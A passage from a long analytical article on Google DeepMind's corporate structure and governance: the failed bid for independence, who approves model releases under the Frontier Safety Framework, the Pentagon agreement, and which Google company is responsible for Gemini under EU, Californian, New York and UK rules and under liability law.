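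The plan was far enough along that the founders flew the entire staff to Scotland to announce it. Olson also told Keen On America that Google had signed a term sheet (a summary of a deal's main points) that promised the new organisation $15 billion over ten years. She discovered this in her own reporting and didn't identify her source.

This plan would have gone much further than the ethics board. A body like a non-profit has no shareholders who can sell it or take its profits, so Google would have lost at least some of an owner's rights. The new board would have overseen the whole organisation and controlled any AGI that DeepMind built. It is unclear whether Google would have kept a minority stake or a licence to use the research.

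DeepMind Labs Limited, which is registered at Companies House, may have been set up as part of the plan. It dates from August 2019, while the talks were going on, and it has no shares, which would have suited an organisation without owners. The connection is only a guess based on its date and legal form.

Google called off the talks in April 2021. Olson first reported this in The Wall Street Journal the following month, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* summarises her article. The reason Google gave DeepMind was that a non-profit structure made no sense after Google had invested so much money, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

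That is a reasonable position for an owner. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Alphabet's directors would have had to explain to shareholders why they were giving up the results. But DeepMind was already losing large sums during the negotiations, so the losses don't explain why Google agreed to the plan and then changed its mind.

Alphabet's change of chief executive from Page to Pichai in December 2019 may partly explain the decision. Olson says Page trusted Hassabis and had let DeepMind work largely on its own, and that Hassabis lost that connection when Page stepped down. She assumes Pichai made the decision, but she doesn't know.

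In DeepMind's only public comment at the time, a spokesperson said it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had "operational autonomy". This confirms that there were talks about its structure, but not the $15 billion, the politicians or the break with Google, and "within" suggests something more modest than Olson describes.

The founders had asked for oversight by outsiders with legal power over Google. Instead, oversight of DeepMind's future work went to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives.

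### Why the founders couldn't hold Google to the deal

A signed term sheet often isn't binding, because the parties usually intend to write a full contract later. English courts won't enforce a bare agreement to negotiate, as the House of Lords held in *Walford v Miles* (1992). In *SIGA v PharmAthene* (2013), however, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could owe substantial damages for breaking an express promise to negotiate in good faith along the lines of a term sheet.

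Even a binding term sheet would have been hard to enforce, because the natural claimant was DeepMind Technologies and Google could replace the directors who would have decided whether to sue. The founders' real bargaining power was that they and their researchers could resign.

Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, took that route in August 2026, when he left to start Discovery Loop. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean told The New York Times that being outside a public company gives the team room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. Discovery Loop is legally independent, but it relies on Alphabet as a founding investor and as the supplier of its computing.

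An independent DeepMind would also soon have needed more money and chips from Google or one of its rivals, which could have asked for a lot in return. The reported $15 billion came to $1.5 billion a year, well above DeepMind Technologies' administration expenses of £717 million in 2019. By 2024 those expenses had reached about $1.4 billion, and they may have excluded most of the computing costs.

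### The directors and the managers

With the talks over, DeepMind Technologies remained an ordinary subsidiary, and two separate lines of authority run through its work.

DeepMind Holdings owns the company's only share and can appoint or remove the company's directors. In 2024 the directors were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of whom belongs to the laboratory's leadership. According to that year's accounts, the directors delegate operational decisions to management, and Alphabet's board also receives information.

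A researcher reports through her team leaders to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, and he reports to Pichai. This reporting line crosses company boundaries, since a London researcher's manager may be on Google LLC's payroll.

Kavukcuoglu can move a hundred people in London from protein research to coding models without a vote of the DeepMind Technologies board. But he can't approve the company's annual accounts, because the law gives that job to its directors. The directors, or someone they have authorised, must also act for the company when it pays a dividend or signs a lease.

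As directors of a British company, Yi and Bohan must use independent judgement and promote the success of DeepMind Technologies, so they can't simply obey Alphabet. They would have to refuse an instruction to make the company break the law, and if it were close to insolvency, they would also have to consider its creditors. These duties rarely produce a conflict while the company is healthy, since a healthy company with one owner usually succeeds by doing what that owner wants. The owner can also replace directors it disagrees with.

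### Changes of leadership from 2023 to 2026

The management line has changed three times since 2023, while the company's board has stayed the same, at least until November 2025.

When Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain in 2023, Hassabis took charge of the combined unit. He told staff that it needed "to simplify the way we make decisions", and he put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the Scientific Board that would oversee its research. In October 2024 Google moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, so Hassabis now managed a consumer product as well as the research behind it.

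On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management. Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. He oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to the staff messages that Pichai and Hassabis published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. He also advises Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders.

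The change may have been smaller than it looked. The Information reported that Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day, while Hassabis was its public face. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that some employees still saw a loss of standing, because Hassabis had been a chief executive and Kavukcuoglu is only a senior vice president. Both are management titles, so Hassabis's departure from the post took no legal power away from the British company.

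"Chair" is a management title here too. In a British company, the chair is normally a director whom the other directors choose to run their meetings. Google DeepMind isn't a company and has no board of directors. Hassabis called the job a "strategic role", and neither he nor Pichai mentioned a seat on any company's board. If Hassabis had joined the board of DeepMind Technologies, the company would have had to notify Companies House within 14 days. Being Alphabet's chief scientist doesn't make him one of its directors either.

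After the announcement, three engineers at Google DeepMind said that Google was partly absorbing the lab (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). One called this a "small step" in a long trend, and another said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting from London to California and said that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

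None of them named a team that had left Google DeepMind for another part of Google. The moves on record were into the laboratory. Google Brain joined in 2023 and the app team in 2024. Kavukcuoglu kept the models, the research and the app together in 2026. The engineers' complaint is more believable as a description of who has influence than as a claim that Google has broken up the unit. If the laboratory takes in a large part of Google's business, it will come to resemble Google, even without losing a team.

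### Who approves a model release

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Products that use the models go through other reviews, so the forum's approval of a new Gemini model would not cover a shopping assistant built on it.

The forum's decisions on the most serious dangers follow Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of rules for testing and releasing advanced models. Version 3.1 dates from 17 April and was still the latest in late July. The rules depend on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it could create a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less severe harm.

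Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to these levels. Later versions need a full assessment only if they have meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for release. A model that reaches no level counts as an acceptable risk. If it reaches a level for misuse, Google can still release it on two conditions:

- **Safeguards:** measures such as training the model to refuse and monitoring its users have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.
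- **Security:** the weights have adequate protection against theft, or the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

Both conditions leave plenty of room for judgement, and staff may consider what rival models can already do. Suppose a new Gemini model could give a novice useful help with a dangerous virus, and a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help with few safeguards. Google could reason that releasing its own model would add little risk. That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every laboratory adopted it, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

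The safeguards condition for misuse applies only to releases outside Google. The company can keep developing a model or use it internally without meeting that condition, though the security condition still applies. For models that could speed up AI research, high-risk internal use also requires safeguards.

It is much less clear who makes these judgements. The framework allows an "appropriate governance function" to excuse low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, from the full assessment. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the new section on governance doesn't specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. The *Progress Report* names the forum but doesn't list its members or explain how they vote. Pichai could presumably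 overrule them, since the head of the laboratory reports to him.

The GovAI writer also noticed that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". This could be a step towards identifying a responsible company, but "Google" might mean Google LLC or the whole business.

The AGI Futures Council sits above the forum and consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It makes recommendations about the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. Most of Alphabet's directors aren't executives, so they may give the council some distance from daily management. But they all owe their duties to Alphabet, and the council only advises. The ethics board of 2014, by contrast, was supposed to have independent members and the legal power to refuse.

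### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use the Gemini models on its classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Nolan reported that more than 580 Google staff, including some senior researchers at the laboratory, later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Pichai was the right person to write to, because neither Yi nor Bohan manages Google's sales, and Hassabis, who still ran the laboratory, ranked below him.

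One of the group's companies must have signed the contract, but news reports say only that "Google" did. The signer was most likely Google LLC or Google Public Sector, the subsidiary that sells to American government agencies and in 2025 won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million. DeepMind Technologies is unlikely to have signed it, because all its revenue in 2024 came from other companies in the group.

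The *Frontier Safety Framework* wouldn't have settled whether to make the deal. Its misuse rules deal with "threat actors", people who would use a model to cause harm, and Google presumably doesn't count the American military among them. The forum can decide that a model is safe enough to release, while other managers decide which customers get it and on what terms.

Google had made promises that might have stopped the agreement. In 2015 Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that the terms of the sale ruled out military or intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. If that term was binding, it had the same weakness as the review agreement, because Google came to control the company with the most obvious right to enforce it. Former shareholders might also have had rights, depending on what they signed. Google could argue that a promise about DeepMind's technology never covered Gemini,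 because Gemini also draws on the work of Google Brain.

In 2018, after protests over a Pentagon project called Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge was company policy rather than a contract, and Google removed it in February 2025, which set off the union campaign in London.

The Pentagon contract contains some restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the laboratory, dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety there for more than two years, spent months arguing against the deal inside the company and tried to win Dean's support. He resigned in June. Their experiences suggest that the laboratory's researchers can object to a use of their models but have no formal way to block it.

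OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A company can refuse such a contract, but refusing harms its whole business. At Google, Pichai would have had to weigh that harm for the entire group, including Google Cloud's government business.

### Arguments for and against integration

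Google's main argument for running the laboratory as part of its main business is speed. In his memo on the merger, Hassabis argued that combining researchers with Google's computing power would produce better AI sooner. Events before the merger support his argument. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Olson says that DeepMind was more interested in games during those years, and that Google held back its own chatbots partly to protect its search business. Because Google was cautious and had two laboratories, nobody was clearly responsible for turning the transformer into a product.

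Results since then have been mixed. Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency. By August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding enough. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, but the new management can't take much credit because work on Gemini 4 had begun before the August changes. The lead and the delays both occurred under the same integrated structure, so the structure can't fully explain either.

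Critics think the laboratory has lost its scientific character because of integration. In 2025 it introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, to keep useful results from competitors. Researchers at Zeki, a firm that tracks where technical talent moves, suggested to Fortune (2026) that these restrictions had weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. Of the people who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

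The departures are weak evidence about independence. Meta is a giant advertising company like Google, so someone who moves there is unlikely to be escaping corporate control. Employees also mentioned burnout, generous offers, and the chance to own shares in a laboratory before it goes public.

A more serious criticism is that, outside the group, only governments and courts can now stop Google from using AGI as it likes. In *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, Olson calls the old ethics boards "a whitewash". That is harsh on the founders, who seem to have spent years trying to get something better, but she is right about the outcome. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that some engineers fear the "firewall" between the laboratory and Google is now breaking down. If so, that separation depended on habit and personal trust.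 Legally, Google has been able to overrule DeepMind's managers since 2014, unless the review agreement limited that power in ways that remain secret.

For the same reason, Google's assurance about research autonomy deserves limited weight. DeepMind gave a similar assurance about operational autonomy in May 2021, and Google merged it with Google Brain less than two years later. Pichai may well intend to respect Kavukcuoglu's autonomy, but he or a successor can change that policy without anyone's permission.

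The founders' plan might not have worked. OpenAI's non-profit board had legal control of the company and used it in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and computing supplier, and Altman was back within days. A DeepMind board of former politicians would have had a better claim to represent the public, but it would still have needed researchers willing to stay and a company willing to supply the chips.

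## Which company AI laws hold responsible

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Google LLC is probably responsible for Gemini under each of them, but the laws define the responsible party by what it does rather than by name. The EU regulates whoever puts a model on the market, while California and New York regulate whoever trains it, and in a group like Alphabet those could be different companies.

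### The provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main duties for AI models on the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider of a general-purpose AI model as anyone who develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it.

Suppose a supermarket chain pays a software firm to build a model, then sells access to it under the chain's own brand. The chain is the provider even though the software firm trained the model, because only the chain put it on the market. The Commission gave a similar example in its July 2025 guidelines.

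Google LLC owns the DeepMind trademarks and licensed the first Gemma models, while DeepMind Technologies sells nothing to the public. Google LLC could still be the provider of Gemini even if DeepMind Technologies did much of the work, because a company that pays another to develop a model can be its provider.

A provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

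These duties apply once a model is on the market, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, so training a model doesn't trigger them by itself. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. If Google trained a dangerous model and never offered it in Europe, the Act would barely regulate it.

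### The companies that contract with users

Google's terms of service offer some evidence about which company puts Gemini on the market. They name these contracting parties:

| Product | United States | European Economic Area | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google LLC | Google Ireland Limited | Google LLC |
| Gemini developer interface (API) | Google LLC | Google LLC, unless extra terms name another company | Google LLC, unless extra terms name another company |
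| Gemini through Google Cloud | Google LLC | Usually Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Usually Google Cloud EMEA Limited |

The entries for the app come from Google's general terms of May 2024. Google moved British users' contracts from Google Ireland to Google LLC in 2020, after Brexit. Google Cloud EMEA is another Irish company, and Google has separate Cloud companies for a few European countries. DeepMind Technologies isn't a party to any of these terms. Google can change them, and large customers may negotiate their own.

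Google Ireland supplies the Gemini app to the European public, so a regulator could argue that it is the provider. But to be the provider, it would also need to have developed Gemini or had it developed, and there is no public sign that it did. The company had turnover of €95.1 billion and 5,331 staff in 2025, according to The Irish Times (2026). Most of its revenue comes from advertising, and most of its staff work in sales and marketing.

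The argument is stronger for the app than for the model. The Act distinguishes a model, such as Gemini 4 Argon, from an AI system, which is a product built on a model. Google Ireland could be the provider of the Gemini app in Europe while Google LLC is the provider of the model inside it. Google Ireland could also be just the app's importer or distributor, roles the Act defines only for systems.

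Until 2026, splitting the roles between two companies might also have split the supervision. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also supervised systems built on them, but only if the same provider had developed both. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends this to providers "forming part of the same undertaking". With a few exceptions, such as systems for critical infrastructure, the AI Office now supervises the app whichever Google company provides it. The amendment also covers AI built into very large search engines, which include Google Search.

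### The representative in Europe

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office.

Google LLC is American, so it needs a representative in the EU. Google Ireland is the obvious candidate, though Google could have chosen another EU subsidiary or an outside firm. DeepMind Technologies can't be the representative because Britain is no longer in the EU, and it would need one too if it were the provider.

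If a representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations under the Act, it must give up its mandate and tell the AI Office why. This duty is awkward for a subsidiary such as Google Ireland, because its directors would be reporting a company that controls them and can replace them. Acting as representative doesn't make a company liable for the provider's fines under the model rules.

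The European Commission's template for the public summary of training data has spaces for the names of the provider and its representative. If Google fills them in with full company names, readers could tell from its summaries which company is the provider and which is the representative.

### Who signed the code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "Google" as a signatory without specifying which company that is.

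Google's announcement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, is no more specific about which company is signing. It uses "we" throughout. Its author, Kent Walker, was president of global affairs at both Google and Alphabet, according to PPC Land, so his job title doesn't identify the company either.

Google LLC is probably the company that signed the GPAI Code of Practice. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) is addressed to providers, so a company that signed was presenting itself as a provider. The signed form should identify the company, but the Commission publishes only the list of signatories.

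Signing makes enforcement more predictable, because the Commission concentrates on whether a signatory follows the code. But following the code doesn't give a signatory a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, as the preamble to the July amendment makes clear, and the Commission can still investigate.

### How large a fine could be

The provider's duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. For models already on the market in August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the provider has until August 2027 to comply.

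The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU. It can also fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher.

The percentage makes the choice of company very important. These are the maximum fines for three possible answers, using the latest turnover available for each:

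- **DeepMind Technologies:** 3% of £1,325 million is about £40 million.
- **Google Ireland:** 3% of €95.1 billion is about €2.9 billion, more than half the company's pre-tax profit in 2025.
- **The whole Alphabet group:** 3% of about $403 billion is about $12 billion.

Google LLC doesn't publish its own accounts, so nobody outside the group can do this calculation for it alone. But if its turnover includes its subsidiaries' turnover, the result would be close to the group's figure, because Google's businesses bring in more than 99% of Alphabet's revenue.

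For AI systems, the July amendment lets the AI Office impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. Each day's penalty can be up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be about €13 million for Google Ireland. The AI Office can also enter an operator's premises, but only within the EU, so it can't make an unannounced visit to Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

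### Whether the AI Act follows competition law

EU competition law avoids most of these problems because it applies to "undertakings", which it treats as single economic units that can consist of several companies. If a subsidiary doesn't decide its own conduct in the market, the Commission can fine the subsidiary and its parent together. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission can presume this when the parent owns all the subsidiary's shares. Parents can try to disprove it, but they rarely succeed.

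The Commission applied this rule to Google in 2017, when it fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. It made Alphabet jointly liable for only €523.5 million of the total, because Alphabet became Google's parent in October 2015, years after the infringement began.

If the AI Act worked the same way, it would hardly matter which company had trained or marketed Gemini, because the Commission could fine Google LLC and Alphabet together and base the maximum fine on the whole group's turnover.

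That reading has some support. Article 99, which sets the Act's penalties for AI systems, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", and so does the new rule on who supervises the Gemini app. The Act doesn't define the word, so a court would probably look to competition law for a definition. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice did this for data protection fines and held that the maximum depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking.

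But Article 101, which sets the fines for models, refers to providers and "their" turnover. Parliament and the governments amended Article 99 in July but not Article 101. They also wrote about several "providers" within one undertaking, which makes sense only if a provider can be smaller than the undertaking it belongs to. The preamble to the data protection law that the court applied in *ILVA* also refers expressly to competition law, while the AI Act has no equivalent reference.

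The natural reading is therefore that the Commission must address a fine for a model to the provider, and can't simply add Alphabet. It is less clear whether the Commission can count the whole group's turnover when it sets the maximum. It has a good practical argument for doing so, because a group could otherwise make a small subsidiary the provider of its most dangerous model and limit the maximum fine to €15 million. Counting only the provider's turnover would lower Google's maximum fine very little if the provider is Google LLC, whose businesses earn nearly all the group's revenue, but would lower it a great deal if the provider were DeepMind Technologies.

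### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

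Google doesn't publish this figure for Gemini. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Gemini Ultra took about half that amount in 2023, and Google has since spent far more on computing, so its current frontier models almost certainly qualify.

The definition depends on which company "trained" the model. Unlike the EU's law, it has no test of who markets the model, so a company that only sells access to Gemini, as Google Cloud EMEA does, isn't a frontier developer. The law's list of definitions includes neither "trained" nor "person".

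Google LLC is again the best candidate. It probably owns most of the computers, and it seems to employ the American researchers. It also likely orders the research from DeepMind Technologies, in which case it arguably "initiated" the training even if people in London ran it.

SB 53 doesn't limit a model to one developer, so DeepMind Technologies may be a frontier developer too. The case is plausible but weaker. A company can train a model with borrowed staff and rented machines, so DeepMind Technologies could qualify if its research contract covers the training of Gemini.

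The law puts most of its duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same owner. If Alphabet formed a new company with no revenue to train the next Gemini, that company would still be large because Alphabet's revenue would count. But Alphabet wouldn't become a developer just because its revenue counted. The rule therefore prevents a group from avoiding the duties by using a small subsidiary, but doesn't make the whole group responsible for them.

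A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, which can be a model card. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

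Some of these rules are hard to apply to a group made up of separate companies. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a "third party", a term the law doesn't define. If DeepMind Technologies were the only developer and Google LLC counted as a third party, giving Google LLC the finished model could require a public report before any customer had seen it. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the group's own use as internal. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where an internal deployment is one restricted to "Google employees".

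Google DeepMind publishes the framework on its website, but the framework refers only to "Google". SB 53 doesn't seem to require a more specific name. A transparency report must include the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer and the languages the model supports, but the list of required contents doesn't include the developer's legal name.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the American law firm Steptoe. Alphabet takes in that much revenue about every 80 seconds, so it makes little financial difference which Google company pays for a single violation. Which company is the developer matters more for who must hand over information and whose statements the law covers. It also affects the law's whistleblower protections.

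### New York's RAISE Act

A much-amended version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies most of California's SB 53. Its definitions of frontier developer, frontier model and affiliate are nearly identical to California's, as is its $500 million threshold. Google LLC is therefore the most likely developer under this law too. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but having Gemini users in the state is enough to meet that condition.

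New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a Google UK researcher in London finds the evidence on a Friday evening, a court may have to decide whether Google LLC "learned" it then, so the developer's safest course is to assume that it did.

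A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and can write detailed rules, a power that California's agency largely lacks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in 2025. The amendments bring the two states' laws closer together, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

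Unlike California's law, New York's defines "person". The term includes companies, any other non-governmental organisation and a "group of persons acting in concert". New York could therefore argue that Google LLC, Google UK and DeepMind Technologies are jointly one developer. It might also argue that Google DeepMind, which isn't a legal entity, is an "organisation" under this law. That would help establish that someone had a duty, but the state would still have to collect any penalty from a legal entity. The law also lets a developer argue that somebody else is responsible for a harm, so one Google company could try to blame another.

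The most useful difference is that New York will make developers identify themselves. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement must include:

- the developer's identity and all the names it does business under;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
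- anyone who owns at least half of it, if its ultimate parent is publicly traded;
- three people whom officials can contact.

The developer has to renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model's ownership changes. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so from early 2027 there should be an official public record of which Google company claims to be Gemini's developer. That record won't bind California or the EU, but Google would find it hard to name a different developer there.

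President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

### The British memorandum

Britain has relied more on voluntary agreements. The most important one for Google is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published on 11 December 2025. The parties are the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology and Google LLC, with its address in Mountain View. "Google DeepMind" in the document refers to Google LLC.

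The memorandum's party is Google LLC, which is some of the clearest evidence of which company the name "Google DeepMind" refers to. The government was dealing with a London laboratory and could have chosen the British company, DeepMind Technologies, but the memorandum doesn't mention it. Hassabis signed as "Co-Founder and CEO, Google DeepMind". He has since given up that job, but Google LLC is still the party.

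The memorandum promises "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It also covers joint safety research, cyber defence, public services and British researchers' access to scientific tools. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, so it should expire around the end of 2028.

The memorandum isn't legally binding. Its text describes it as voluntary and rules out any financial commitment. If Google LLC gave the institute a new model a week after its public release, it would be clear which company had broken its promise, because the memorandum names Google LLC. The government could complain or withdraw its cooperation, but it couldn't get a court order or damages.

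The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. It began making voluntary testing agreements with AI companies in 2024, under an earlier name. Both bodies generally publish announcements and summaries rather than full agreements. When an announcement refers only to "Google DeepMind", readers cannot tell which company signed, what access it promised or whether either side could enforce the agreement.

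### When a unit without legal personality makes a promise

A promise made in the name "Google DeepMind" can still be legally binding. Companies often make contracts under trading names, and courts work out which company was behind the name. If a manager at the laboratory books a conference hall as "Google DeepMind" and nobody pays, the hall's owner can sue the company that the manager was acting for. The invoice, the manager's employer and earlier dealings would help to identify that company.

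General promises about safety are harder to enforce. A statement on a website that "we" will test every model usually isn't addressed to anyone in particular, and nobody has given anything in return for it. Courts don't normally treat such statements as contracts, even when a named company makes them, so an outsider normally has no contract to rely on if the laboratory's leaders change the policy.

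At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish information about its models' capabilities, limits and risks. It was clear which company had made the promise, but there was no penalty for keeping it late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson had said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. Google published it later that month.

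A law can fill this gap. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish its risk report by the day it releases a new frontier model. If Google released such a model in the same way now, California could seek a penalty, though Google might argue that an early version was only for testing, which the law exempts. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own published framework, as the RAISE Act will. The promises that "Google" makes in the *Frontier Safety Framework* therefore have legal force even though the document doesn't identify a company, because the law binds whichever company is the developer.

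That force is limited because Google writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Vague commitments are also hard to enforce. When Google promises to reduce a risk to "an acceptable level", the state would have to prove that no reasonable developer could have accepted the remaining risk, or that Google didn't believe its own assessment.

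### The likely company under each law

The table covers Gemini's frontier models except where it mentions the app. "Confidence" refers to the identity of the company, not to whether it has broken any rule.

| Law or undertaking | Responsible party | Likely company | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model | Provider | Google LLC | Fairly high; it owns the laboratory's trademarks and licensed the first Gemma models |
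| EU AI Act: Gemini app | Provider of the AI system | Google LLC or Google Ireland | Low; Google Ireland contracts with users, but Google LLC may have developed the app |
| EU AI Act: contact inside the EU | Authorised representative | Google Ireland | Low; it is the obvious choice, but Google could have chosen another |
| EU code of practice | Signatory, as a provider | Google LLC | Moderate; the Commission lists only "Google" |
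| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Google LLC, perhaps with DeepMind Technologies | Moderate; it depends on who "trained" the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Google LLC, perhaps with other group companies | Moderate until the state publishes its list |
| UK memorandum (not binding) | Named party | Google LLC | Certain; the text names it |

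## Which company can be sued, and when the parent pays

Regulators enforce the AI laws, so someone who has lost money, privacy or a family member because of an AI model usually has to rely on older law, and has to choose which company to sue. Limited liability protects a parent company only as a shareholder, so a parent that did something wrong itself still has to pay.

### A company's own acts and those of its staff

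The simplest claim is against the company that committed the wrong. For example, a company that copies a book without permission infringes copyright, and the author can sue it without mentioning any parent or subsidiary. Most lawsuits over Gemini are claims of this kind against Google LLC.

Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is often liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An English court asks whether the wrongdoer was an employee, or in a similar position, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor posted the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The Supreme Court held that the supermarket wasn't vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta rather than doing his work. An employer could probably use the same defence if a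 researcher leaked a model's weights out of spite, though a claimant might still blame the company's own poor security.

Identifying the responsible employer is harder when one company lends staff to another, as seems to happen at Google DeepMind. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone. The contract described the driver as the hirer's servant, but the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because it hadn't given up control over how he worked the crane.

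Both companies can also be liable. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate supplied by one firm to another crawled through ducting and flooded a factory. Each firm had a supervisor who could have stopped him, and the Court of Appeal made the firms share the damages equally.

If a London researcher makes a careless mistake, the first company to consider is Google UK, which probably employs her. DeepMind Technologies might share the liability because it pays for her work and sells the results. But if her manager is on Google LLC's payroll, a claimant could argue that Google LLC is the company that borrowed her. California's courts also accept that two employers can be liable for a lent worker.

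### When a parent has its own duty of care

A parent company can be liable in negligence to people its subsidiary has harmed. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a mining subsidiary and its British parent, Vedanta, over pollution from a copper mine. The UK Supreme Court let the claim against Vedanta proceed. It held that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, controlled, supervised or advised on the subsidiary's relevant work, and that owning the shares isn't enough to create one.

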